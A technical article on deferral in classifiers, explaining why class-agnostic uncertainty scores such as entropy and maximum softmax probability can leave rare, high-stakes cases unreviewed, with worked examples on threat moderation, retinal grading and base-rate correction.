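# Class-conditional and cost-sensitive deferral: why class-agnostic uncertainty scores can miss rare, high-stakes errors

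## Deferral, confidence scores and error rates by class

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. It may sort retinal photographs by stage of disease, or online posts into ordinary posts, spam and threats. Some classifiers can also pass a case to a human reviewer instead of acting on their own prediction. Researchers call this deferral, or sometimes rejection, abstention or escalation.

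Deferral makes sense where reviewers are scarce and the classifier is more reliable on some cases than on others. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out that a model which defers its doubtful cases performs better on the ones it keeps and still saves most of the human labour. They call the doubt ambiguity when a case falls where the classes overlap or where the model is too crude to tell them apart, and novelty when the case is unlike anything in the training data. An ordinary classifier's output probabilities mainly reflect ambiguity, which is the kind of doubt most deferral systems act on.

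The usual way to choose which cases to defer is to score how uncertain the classifier is about each one and defer those with the highest scores. The score usually doesn't depend on which classes the classifier is unsure about. A post that is either ordinary or spam can get the same score as a post that is either ordinary or a death threat, even though missing a death threat is much more harmful than missing spam. Class-conditional deferral makes the choice depend on the class in question, and cost-sensitive deferral makes it depend on how serious each mistake would be.

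For example, a platform might receive 10,000 new posts, of which 100 are credible threats of violence and 9,900 are ordinary posts or spam. Its reviewers have time to read 1,000 posts, so the classifier must label the other 9,000 itself. Threats are the critical class, meaning a class whose members can cause serious harm if missed. Ordinary posts and spam are both safe classes, since confusing one with the other does little harm. The system dismisses an unreviewed post when it labels it ordinary or spam, and flags it when it labels it a threat.

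### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Most modern classifiers output a probability for every class as well as a label, which is the class with the highest probability. For one post, the probabilities might be 0.85 ordinary, 0.10 spam and 0.05 threat, so the label would be "ordinary". To add deferral, a designer computes an uncertainty score from the probabilities and sets a threshold above which cases go to a reviewer.

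Coverage is the share of all cases that the system decides itself. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

coverage = cases the system decides ÷ all cases

selective risk = errors on the cases the system decides ÷ cases the system decides

The platform sends 1,000 of its 10,000 posts to reviewers, so its coverage is 90%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies deferral to identifying molecules from mass spectra, describes the usual trade-off, in which a stricter threshold reduces the risk on the cases the model keeps but also reduces coverage. A system can reach a very low selective risk by deciding almost nothing, but Hendrickx and colleagues note that this is as little use in practice as deciding almost everything badly. Selective risk therefore means little without the coverage, and a fair comparison of two systems holds coverage fixed.

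A threshold on probabilities also relies on those probabilities being roughly accurate. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model labels many posts with 80% confidence, then 80% of those labels are correct. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines perfect calibration as this agreement at every level of confidence. The common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the cases into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct labels, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of cases in it.

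*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) audited a cheap commercial model on 142,658 human-rated online comments and found a large gap between its stated probabilities and the raters' judgments. When the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, on average only 49% of raters had called it toxic. On a natural sample of the traffic, the model's expected calibration error was 0.33, which a standard correction after training reduced to 0.13. Fourteen larger language models, tested on 56 comments, had expected calibration errors from 0.05 (GPT-5.6-sol) to 0.19 (Claude Haiku 4.5). The figures for individual models are rough because the test set was so small, but the spread is wide enough to show that a stated probability of 0.9 means different things from different models.

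A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell the classes apart. A model that gave each of the 10,000 posts a 1% chance of being a threat would be perfectly calibrated on threats, but its scores would not help anyone find them.

### Two common scores

The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the highest class probability. For the post with class probabilities 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, it is 0.15. If the model is calibrated, this is the chance that the predicted label is wrong. Papers often name the score after the maximum softmax probability. Softmax is the function that turns a neural network's raw outputs into probabilities.

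The other common score is entropy, which uses the whole list of probabilities. For K classes with probabilities p₁ to p_K it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K).

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. Its maximum is ln K, when all K classes are equally probable. With three classes, it ranges from 0 to about 1.10.

The two scores often agree, but they can rank two cases in opposite order. Suppose a system can send only one more post to review, and must choose between one with class probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and another with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. One minus the highest probability is 0.5 for the first post and 0.4 for the second, so the system would send the first. Entropy is 0.69 for the first and 0.95 for the second, because the second post's probability is spread across all three classes, so a system using entropy would send the second.

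One minus the highest probability and entropy are both class-agnostic scores, meaning that they stay the same when the class names are swapped. Formally, a score s is class-agnostic if s(p₁, …, p_K) has the same value for every ordering of the probabilities. One minus the highest probability meets this definition because the largest number in a list does not depend on the list's order, and entropy meets it because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

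Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, give an example from the grading of retinal disease, with two safe grades followed by two critical ones. The outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4, 0) have the same highest-probability score, 0.4, and the same entropy, about 0.67. But the first output is split between two safe grades, while the second gives a 40% chance of disease that needs treatment. Similarly, on the platform, a post that is 0.6 ordinary and 0.4 spam gets the same scores as one that is 0.6 ordinary and 0.4 threat. More training data or better calibration would not help, since both outputs could be perfectly accurate and the formulas don't depend on which class each probability belongs to.

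These simple scores are good at reducing the total number of errors, though. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) compares the highest-probability score with mutual information, another class-agnostic score, which is based on how far several versions of a model disagree. The highest-probability score did better when the most uncertain images were deferred in a test on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The paper suggests this is because some errors come from images that are hard for any model and others from what this model has failed to learn. The highest probability responds to both, while mutual information responds only to the failure to learn. Rabanser and Papernot also keep the highest-probability score as a baseline, citing a large comparison in which it was often hard to beat.

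### Chow's rule

The highest-probability score also has a mathematical argument behind it. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best possible rule for rejecting cases in pattern recognition and works out how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises.

The rule uses a simple system of prices. A correct label costs nothing. A wrong label costs 1, whatever the true class and whatever the mistake. A deferral costs c, the same for every case. Suppose also that the system knows the true class probabilities for a case. If it assigns the label j, it is wrong with probability 1 − p_j, so the expected cost of that label is 1 − p_j. The cheapest label is the one with the highest probability, and its expected cost is one minus that probability. Deferring costs c. The system should therefore defer when

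1 − highest probability > c,

which is the same as

highest probability < 1 − c.

At exactly 1 − c, the two options have the same expected cost, so either is optimal. Choosing the lower-cost option for each case is also the best policy for the whole stream, as Soen (2025) sets out in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*. The total expected cost is an average over cases, and deferring one case does not change the cost of any other, so minimizing the cost of each case also minimizes the average.

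If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, c is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. The post with 0.85 for "ordinary" stays with the system, at an expected cost of 0.15. A post with 0.70 for ordinary, 0.25 for spam and 0.05 for threat would have an expected cost of 0.30 if the system decided, so it goes to a reviewer at a cost of 0.2. For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives the rule as deferring whenever the probability of the positive class lies between c and 1 − c, here between 0.2 and 0.8. The paper assumes c is below 0.5. Above that, nothing would be deferred, because the more likely of two labels has at most a 0.5 probability of being wrong.

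The platform in the example has no set cost per review, only capacity for 1,000 reviews, but the same reasoning applies. Deferring a post removes its expected error, which is one minus its highest probability, from the automatic side. The platform therefore minimizes expected errors among the remaining 9,000 posts by deferring the 1,000 whose highest probability is lowest. In effect, the review capacity determines c by setting 1 − c at the level that a tenth of the posts' highest probabilities fall below.

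Calibration matters more when each deferral has a cost than when a quota limits the number of reviews. In Yadav's audit, the model rated some comments 0.97 toxic, while the raters' figure was 49%. At c = 0.2, the system would decide these comments itself because their expected cost appears to be 0.03. If the raters' figure is the true frequency, the expected cost is 0.51 and all of them should go to a reviewer. With a fixed quota, only the order of the cases matters. Rabanser and Papernot show that recalibration doesn't change which cases are deferred if it keeps the scores in the same order. Temperature scaling, the most widely used correction, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant. It can reorder cases slightly, but in their tests on CIFAR-100 it improved calibration markedly and hardly changed the trade-off between accuracy and coverage.

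In practice, we only have estimates of the true probabilities. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule then loses its guarantee. They prefer to set the threshold from the classifier's rates of correct and false detections on real data.

Chow's rule handles rare, serious errors badly because it assigns every mistake a loss of 1. Mistaking a death threat for an ordinary post therefore counts the same as mistaking spam for one. The derivation doesn't require equal losses. Soen states the rule in a general form, in which the system defers when the expected loss of its prediction reaches c, and the loss can be any function of the true class and the prediction. Cost-sensitive deferral uses the same comparison but lets the loss vary by type of error. Research on deferral has often kept the losses equal. For example, Rabanser and Papernot compare classifiers with an ideal one that ranks its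 cases perfectly by correctness, which counts all errors alike, and they leave class-dependent costs to future work. Using the same c for every case also assumes that the reviewer is equally good on all of them, which real reviewers are not.

### Two policies with the same error rate

Selective risk, like Chow's rule, weights all errors equally. Suppose the platform tests two deferral policies on its 10,000 posts. Each policy defers 1,000 posts and leaves 9,000 to the system, which makes 180 errors on them. The policies differ in what happens to the 100 threats.

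| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats the system dismisses | 10 | 25 |
| Threats the system defers | 85 | 15 |
| Threats the system flags | 5 | 60 |
| All errors on the 9,000 posts the system decides | 180 | 180 |
| Selective risk | 2% | 2% |
| Critical miss rate | 10% | 25% |
| Retained false negative rate | 67% | 29% |

The two policies have the same selective risk. Policy B makes 15 fewer errors on ordinary posts and spam but dismisses 15 more threats, so the total number of errors is the same.

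Whether policy B appears to protect people from threats less well than policy A depends on the denominator. The critical miss rate is the share of all critical cases that the system dismisses as safe. The system dismisses 10 of 100 threats under policy A and 25 of 100 under policy B. The retained false negative rate is the share of non-deferred critical cases that the system dismisses. Policy A left 15 threats with the system, which dismissed 10 of them (67%), while policy B left 85, of which the system dismissed 25 (29%). By this measure, policy A looks more than twice as bad.

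A simple identity connects the two:

critical miss rate = retained false negative rate × share of critical cases retained.

Under policy A, the classifier misses 67% of the 15% of threats that are retained, or 10% of all threats. Under policy B, it misses 29% of the 85% that are retained, or 25% of all threats. Policy A has a high error rate on retained threats largely because its deferral works well. It sends nearly every threat that raises any doubt to a reviewer, so the few it retains are mostly ones that the classifier mistakes for harmless posts.

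The retained false negative rate can also change while the number of missed threats stays the same. Suppose policy A stopped deferring 60 threats that the classifier would have flagged correctly, and used those review places for spam. It would still dismiss the same 10 threats, but it would now defer 25 and flag 65. The retained false negative rate would drop from 67% to 13%.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, draw a parallel distinction for errors in general. Selective risk is the chance of an error among the cases the system accepts. Generalized risk is the chance, among all incoming cases, that the system accepts a case and gets it wrong. For policies A and B, generalized risk is 180 in 10,000, or 1.8%. They argue that selective risk is the right figure for a patient who has just received an automatic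 result and wants to know how far to trust it. They recommend generalized risk for comparing whole systems, since it applies to any incoming case before the system has decided whether to keep it. When they averaged over all thresholds, replacing selective risk with generalized risk substantially changed the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six data sets.

The same distinction applies to the two miss measures within the critical class. The critical miss rate is the better measure for choosing between policies at equal coverage, because its denominator is the same for every policy and it measures what matters to the people at risk, the share of threats that no reviewer will see. It counts every deferred threat as caught, which is correct only if the reviewer recognises it. The retained false negative rate is useful for auditing the automatic part of the system. Under policy A, it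 is a good reason not to trust the classifier with the threats it keeps. However, it is often based on few cases, which makes it imprecise. If the 10,000 posts were a test sample, 10 dismissals out of 15 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 85%, while 10 out of 100 would give about 6% to 17%.

Published results show the same effect in a milder form. Toure and Stephens tested deferral scores on 7,948 retinal photographs, of which 1,777 showed disease that needed treatment. Each score deferred 20% of the photographs. Toure and Stephens report the retained rate, which they call the "critical false negative rate". Their own score, which measures uncertainty about the critical grades alone, does much better than entropy on this measure. Multiplying the retained rate by the share of critical photographs that each score retained gives the critical miss rate.

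| Score | Critical photographs deferred | Retained false negative rate | Critical miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-class score | 27% | 30% | 22% |
| Mutual information | 33% | 34% | 23% |
| Entropy | 42% | 40% | 23% |

The per-class score's lead over entropy shrinks from ten percentage points to about one, which is close to the margin of error on the rates. The system would dismiss roughly 390 critical cases with the per-class score and roughly 410 with entropy. Toure and Stephens consider their policy well targeted because their score defers fewer critical cases and makes fewer mistakes on those it keeps. That claim is harder to accept at a fixed coverage, because all three scores had the same number of review places to fill, and deferring fewer critical photographs meant giving more of those places to patients with mild disease or none. A patient with serious disease had almost the same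 chance of a false all-clear under any of the three scores.

*High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (2026), which traces malicious software to the hacking groups behind it, uses a third convention. It treats abstention as a separate class, so recall (the share of a class that the system correctly identifies) counts every deferred case as a false negative. This is reasonable for measuring how much the system achieves unaided. On the platform, however, it would count 95 of 100 threats as missed under policy A and 40 under policy B, even though reviewers receive 85 of policy A's 95. A published "false negative rate" for a system that defers can therefore mean any of three things, and which of these two policies looks safer depends on which meaning is used.

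## How a class-agnostic score passes over rare critical errors

A class-agnostic score can send reviewers to the wrong cases even when the classifier's probabilities are accurate. The argument has four premises:

1. Review places are limited, so cases compete for them by score.
2. The score does not depend on which classes are in doubt.
3. Some critical cases that the system would dismiss score lower than harmless mix-ups.
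4. Missing a critical case costs far more than a harmless mix-up.

If all four conditions hold, reviewers spend some of their time on harmless mix-ups while the system dismisses critical cases they could have caught. A designer can check most of these conditions on paper, but whether critical misses get low scores depends on the classifier and the data.

### Two posts

Suppose the platform's classifier gives these probabilities for two posts, and there is room to review only one of them.

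| | Ordinary | Spam | Threat | One minus highest probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Post 2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The classifier labels both posts "ordinary". Both scores put post 1 first by a wide margin, although post 2 is eight times as likely to be a threat. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) lists a third popular score, based on the sum of the squared probabilities, where a smaller sum means more doubt. The sum is 0.49 for post 1 and 0.82 for post 2, so this score also puts post 1 first. Nearly all the doubt about post 1 is about whether it is spam, while most of the smaller doubt about post 2 is about whether it is a threat.

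Suppose 1,000 of the platform's 10,000 posts are exactly like post 1 and another 1,000 are exactly like post 2. Suppose also that the probabilities are calibrated and that the classifier labels the other 8,000 posts confidently and correctly. About 10 of the 100 threats are then among the posts like post 1, and about 80 are among the posts like post 2. The platform can review 1,000 posts.

| | Reviewers read the posts like post 1 | Reviewers read the posts like post 2 |
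|---|---|---|
| Spam that the system labels ordinary | 20 | 490 |
| Threats that the system dismisses | 80 | 10 |
| Selective risk | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Critical miss rate | 80% | 10% |

Deferring by a class-agnostic score gives the first column, which has fewer errors overall. The second column has 470 more harmless mix-ups but 70 fewer missed threats, so it is better if missing a threat is more than about seven times as bad as mislabelling spam. For credible threats of violence, the ratio is surely much higher. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which studies software that reads fields in financial documents, proves a general version of this point. When errors differ in their consequences, a single confidence threshold for all fields is generally not the least harmful rule.

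The same score can also defer the right case by luck. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts peer reviews into human-written, AI-generated, and human-written but refined by a language model. One of its examples has probabilities of 0.51 for AI-generated, 0.48 for human-written and 0.01 for refined, almost the same pattern as post 1. But here the near-tie is between the two classes where a mistake could mean a false accusation, so a person should check it. When the system defers reviews whose highest probability is below 0.80, it decides 79% of reviews itself and gets 94.7% of those right. A class-agnostic score works well when the classes the model confuses most often are also the ones where confusion does the most harm.

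### When there are enough reviewers

If the platform could review 2,000 posts, reviewers would read both groups and the score would do no damage. More generally, when the classifier labels a post ordinary or spam, the probability it gives to "threat" is at most one minus the highest probability. If the system decides only posts whose highest probability is at least 0.95, every post it dismisses has at most a 5% estimated chance of being a threat. In the example, posts like post 1 fill all 1,000 review places. The most doubtful posts left to the system are those like post 2, whose highest probability is 0.90, so their estimated chance of being a threat could be as high as 10%. That limit is too loose to help much, because an 8% chance in each of 1,000 posts still means about 80 missed threats. More review capacity lowers the limit, but the limit applies only to the estimated probability, which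 may be too low.

*RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) is an example of deferral with very high capacity. Its classifier identifies surface defects in industrial products and sends an image to a person if its highest probability is below 0.90 or the top two probabilities are within 0.10 of each other. In the test, this rule sent 237 of 270 images (88%) to people, including both that the classifier got wrong. The system made no errors on the 33 images it kept, but it saved very little work. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on them goes down to 89%.

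Verboom and colleagues (2025) tested a breast cancer screening system on 41,469 mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. Screening had found 332 cancers in them and another 34 were found between screenings, so fewer than 1% involved cancer. The system decided only the examinations it was confident about, and two radiologists read the rest. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that radiologists still had to read 61.9% of examinations and that cancer detection stayed about the same as when they read everything. According to Healthcare in Europe, the system would have missed only one of the cancers found at screening when the researchers used entropy to measure uncertainty. A class-agnostic score can therefore be safe even when the critical class is very rare, at least when people still read more than half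 of the cases.

Radiologists may need to read fewer examinations if these are chosen by cancer risk instead of general uncertainty. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study in which radiologists read only about a third of examinations, after the AI had excluded those it rated low-risk. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, and the rate of women called back for more tests rose by almost as much. The two studies had different designs, so how they chose examinations can't explain all of the difference in workload.

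### When there are only two classes

The two-post example depends on having two safe classes that the classifier can confuse. If the only classes were "safe" and "threat", every doubt would be about whether a post was a threat. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, note that with two classes, entropy and the highest probability rank all cases in the same order. Both treat a case as more uncertain the closer its probabilities are to 50–50. Among the posts the classifier labels safe, a higher uncertainty score therefore always means a higher probability of a threat, which is the order a platform would want.

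A class-agnostic uncertainty score gives a post with a 0.3 probability of being a threat the same priority for human review as one with a 0.7 probability. The classifier labels the first post safe, so an error would be a missed threat. It labels the second a threat, so an error would be a false alarm, which is usually less serious.

An easy partial remedy is to add up the probabilities of the safe classes before computing the score. Post 1 then has a 0.99 probability of being safe and post 2 has 0.92. One minus the highest probability is 0.01 for post 1 and 0.08 for post 2, so post 2 goes to the reviewer. The formula is the same, but the score is no longer class-agnostic for the original three classes, because someone had to decide which of them are safe.

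The problem also shrinks when the classes are well separated. If the classifier gives nearly every threat a high threat probability, it flags them, leaving few posts like post 2 for the score to pass over. If it can easily tell spam from ordinary posts, there are few posts like post 1 to fill the queue.

### Rare cases are often uncertain

There is good reason to doubt that critical misses receive low uncertainty scores. Classifiers see few examples of rare classes in training, so they tend to be uncertain on such cases as well as less likely to predict those classes. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites several studies in which uncertainty was concentrated in under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticizes confidence-based deferral for falling disproportionately on small subgroups. This is a drawback for people who want a quick automatic decision, but it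 helps if the aim is to send rare threats to a reviewer.

In Toure and Stephens's test on retinal photographs, entropy deferred critical photographs at about twice the overall rate. Without deferral, the classifier would have dismissed 37% of the critical photographs, but it dismissed 40% of those that were not deferred. These figures imply that entropy deferred about 45% of the critical photographs that the classifier would have recognised as critical, but only about 37% of those that it would have dismissed. A class-agnostic score can therefore defer many rare cases and still leave the system with the worst misses, where the classifier is confident and wrong.

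### Jones et al. and the accuracy of the worst group

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, gave early evidence of this on five data sets. In each, the correct label usually occurs with some irrelevant attribute. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no drain, who matter most because nobody has treated them yet.

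Jones and colleagues formed a group for every combination of label and attribute, such as "fluid, no support device". They trained ordinary classifiers without using the groups, then deferred more and more cases, starting with those that had the lowest value for their highest predicted class probability. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy before any deferral.

| Data set | Task | Attribute | Accuracy of the worst group as coverage fell |
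|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (202,599 photographs) | Blond hair or not | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds (11,788 photographs) | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device (156,848 chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lungs or not | Support device, such as a chest drain | Mixed |
| CivilComments (448,000 comments) | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI (412,349 sentence pairs) | How one sentence bears on another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

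Average accuracy rose on all five data sets, but on the three with mixed results, the worst group never gained more than 10 percentage points until coverage was so low that the estimates were noisy. As the researchers explain on the Stanford AI Lab blog, one might have expected the worst group to gain the most, because deferral removes errors and that group has a disproportionate share of them. On MultiNLI, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell from 100% to 50%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

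These groups were usually small. Patients with fluid but no device made up 5,467 of the 112,100 training cases in CheXpert-device, and blond men made up 1,387 of 162,770 in CelebA. Average accuracy alone would hardly show how a system performed on them.

Four of the five tasks have only two classes, so confusion between safe classes can't explain the results, and adding up the safe probabilities wouldn't help. Post 2 had a low score, but the classifier also gave it a well-calibrated 8% probability of being a threat, which a better formula could use. But a classifier that relies on the chest drain may give an untreated patient almost no chance of having fluid, and no formula applied to that output can recover the missing uncertainty.

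### Why confident errors survive deferral

Jones and colleagues explain the results using the margin, which combines the classifier's confidence with whether it is right. For two classes, they define confidence as

confidence = ½ ln(p ÷ (1 − p)),

where p is the highest probability. It is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 1 when p is 0.88. The margin is equal to the confidence if the prediction is correct and to minus the confidence if it is wrong. A confident error therefore has a large negative margin.

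With a threshold τ, the system gets a case right by itself if the margin is at least τ and wrong if the margin is −τ or lower. It defers everything in between. If F(x) is the share of cases with a margin of x or less, the accuracy on the cases that the system keeps is

accuracy = (1 − F(τ)) ÷ (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

Raising the threshold removes the middle of the distribution, so the outcome for each group depends on how much of that group lies far out on either side.

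For example, suppose the margins of a large group follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of a small group follow one with mean −0.3 and the same standard deviation. The small group makes up 5% of all cases. A threshold of 1 has these effects:

| | Accuracy without deferral | Accuracy on retained cases | Share of the group deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 84% | 96% | 48% |
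| Small group | 38% | 29% | 66% |
| All cases | 82% | 93% | 49% |

The system defers two-thirds of the small group's cases, a higher proportion than in the large group, but accuracy on the small group's remaining cases falls. Most of the small group's margins are negative, so deferring the cases with margins near zero leaves mainly confident errors.

Jones and colleagues prove that, for a wide family of symmetric margin distributions, including normal ones, deferral steadily raises a group's accuracy on the cases the system keeps if the group's accuracy without deferral is at least 50%, and steadily lowers it otherwise. The result fits CelebA, where the worst group started below 50%. It does not cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, whose worst groups started above 50% but had lopsided margin distributions with a long tail of confident errors. Accuracy in those groups rose at first and then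 fell.

Even when a group's accuracy rises, it may rise less than it should. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each system with a hypothetical one that keeps the same total numbers of correct and wrong predictions, chosen at random across groups. In the example above, deferral leaves 19% of all errors with the system. Random selection would also leave 19% of the small group's errors, so the system would misclassify about 11% of that group, but it misclassifies 24%. On the real data, the worst group also did substantially worse than it would have under random selection. Jones and colleagues prove that, for many common distributions, this always happens when the worst group's margins have a distribution of the same shape as everyone else's but shifted lower.

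The falling accuracy on CelebA, however, is measured only on the cases that the system keeps, as is the retained false negative rate. In the example, the share of the whole small group that the system misclassifies falls from 62% without deferral to 24% with it. The experiments show that deferral helps the worst group less than others, and that an automatic answer about one of its members can become less trustworthy as the threshold rises. They don't show that deferral harms this group if reviewers are competent, because deferring more cases can never increase the number that a fixed classifier gets wrong by itself.

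Jones and colleagues also measured confidence with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the output varies, but the results were similar or slightly worse. Changing the training helped much more. When they trained the classifier with group DRO, which minimizes the error on whichever group is doing worst, the worst group's accuracy improved consistently as coverage fell. Group DRO needs a group label for every training case, so it only works for weaknesses that someone has already identified.

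### Later tests

Sahoo and colleagues returned to Waterbirds with three newer models that classify photographs by comparing them with written descriptions. A simple set of descriptions had only "waterbird" and "landbird", while a detailed set named 200 species and made the models much more accurate. The score was the gap between the top two outputs, which ranks photographs in the same order as entropy when there are two classes. The table shows the worst group's error rate on the photographs each model kept as the target coverage fell from 90% to 70%.

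| Model | Simple descriptions | Species names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 57% → 61% | 31% → 24% |
| LAION CLIP | 73% → 79% | 30% → 21% |
| SigLIP | 51% → 53% | 7% → 4% |

The error rate rose in all three tests where it started above 50% and fell in all three where it started below, as expected from the 50% boundary. At 80% coverage, the worst group also did clearly worse than under the random comparison in five of these six tests, even though the score tended to rank birds on an unusual background as more doubtful than the rest.

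The same study found an exception in NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings. There, the worst setting did not do clearly worse than under the random comparison. With OpenAI CLIP, the worst setting's error rate fell from 18% to 7% as the target coverage was lowered from 90% to 70%. So deferral doesn't always widen the gaps between groups, and it can work well where a model makes most of its errors in the harder settings with low confidence.

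Switching to another class-agnostic score did not reliably fix the problem. Sahoo and colleagues also tried using the model's largest raw output as the score. On Waterbirds with species names, this spread deferrals more evenly across groups but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points at 80% coverage. On NICO++, it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

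Results on a rare disease are more encouraging. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested deferral on 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. They averaged the accuracy on glaucoma and the accuracy on healthy eyes so that the healthy majority could not dominate. As the system deferred more photographs, this average rose for a score based on the highest probability and for two methods that compare several versions of a network, but fell for Monte Carlo dropout. The researchers had trained the networks on extra glaucoma photographs, which may have helped. The average can also rise when only the accuracy on healthy eyes improves, so the result does not show that the system got better at recognising glaucoma in the photographs it kept.

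## How base rates shape a model's confidence

Post 2 had only an 8% chance of being a threat, so a class-agnostic score does not flag it. But just 1% of the platform's posts are threats, so the content of post 2 raised the probability eightfold. That 1% is the base rate, the share of all cases that belong to a class. When threats are rare, a post can contain strong evidence of a threat and still be far more likely to be harmless.

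### Bayes' rule in odds form

A probability p corresponds to odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so a base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Let T mean that a post is a threat, S that it is safe, and x the content of the post. Bayes' rule gives

P(T | x) = P(T) × P(x | T) ÷ P(x)

P(S | x) = P(S) × P(x | S) ÷ P(x).

Dividing one equation by the other removes P(x) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

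The prior odds, P(T) ÷ P(S), come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio, P(x | T) ÷ P(x | S), measures how many times more common this content is among threats than among safe posts.

Suppose a certain kind of wording appears in 20% of threats and 1% of safe posts, a likelihood ratio of 20. The platform's 10,000 posts include 100 threats, 20 of which contain the wording, and 9,900 safe posts, 99 of which contain it. So 20 of the 119 posts with this wording, or 17%, are threats. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, counting ordinary posts and spam as one safe class.

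| Base rate | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability of a threat | One minus highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 20 to 9 | 69% | 0.31 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 20 to 99 | 17% | 0.17 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 20 to 999 | 2% | 0.02 |

The post's wording is the same in every row, and only the base rate of threats changes. At a base rate of 10%, the classifier labels the post a threat, and at 0.1% it labels the post safe with 98% confidence. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, Chow's rule sends the post to a reviewer in the top row and accepts the "safe" label without review in the other two.

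A post split 60–40 between ordinary and spam has an uncertainty score of about 0.4, however rare threats are. But as threats become rarer, a post with the same evidence of a threat gets a lower score, so it drops further down the review queue, behind more harmless mix-ups between ordinary posts and spam.

### Why a threat probability may be low

A calibrated model should give 17% in the example because about one in six posts with that wording is a threat. Better training will not raise that figure unless the model finds stronger evidence in the posts. If 17% is too high a risk to ignore, the solution is to lower the threshold for action, which depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

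A threat probability can also be too low because the model saw few threats in training and misjudges the evidence. If it treats a post's wording as 5 times more common in threats when the true ratio is 20, it gives the post a 5% probability instead of 17%. These errors vary from post to post, so no single formula corrects them. In extreme cases, the model learns nothing about the rare class. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes a popular method for building decision trees that, when all classes but one are rare, often cuts the tree to a single leaf that labels everything as the common class.

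The model may instead weigh the evidence correctly but combine it with an outdated base rate. Suppose 1% of the posts in its training data were threats, and then a crisis raises the share to 10%. The model will still give the post a 17% chance of being a threat, when the correct probability is 69%. Here the odds are wrong by the same factor for every post, so a formula can correct them.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

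Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, start from a common situation in medicine. Researchers recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people, train a model on them, and then use it on a population where the disease is much rarer. The model's probabilities are right for the 50–50 sample and wrong for the population. To correct them, one divides each class's probability by its share of the training data, multiplies by its share of the new data, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For two classes this is

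corrected p = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × s),

where r is the new base rate divided by the training base rate, and s is the same ratio for the other class.

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of threats and safe posts sees the wording with a likelihood ratio of 20. Its prior odds are 1 to 1, so it gives odds of 20 to 1, or 95%. At the platform's base rate of 1%, r is 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 and s is 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. The corrected probability is

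(20 × 0.02) ÷ (20 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) = 0.4 ÷ 2.38 = 17%.

Elkan proves the same result for two classes and points out that it lets a designer train on balanced data before knowing the real base rate and adjust for it later.

Correcting the base rate never changes which of two posts is more likely to be a threat. It can, however, turn a queue based on general uncertainty upside down:

| Likelihood ratio | Model trained on balanced data | Its uncertainty score | Corrected to a 1% base rate | Corrected score |
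|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.05 | 17% | 0.17 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.50 |

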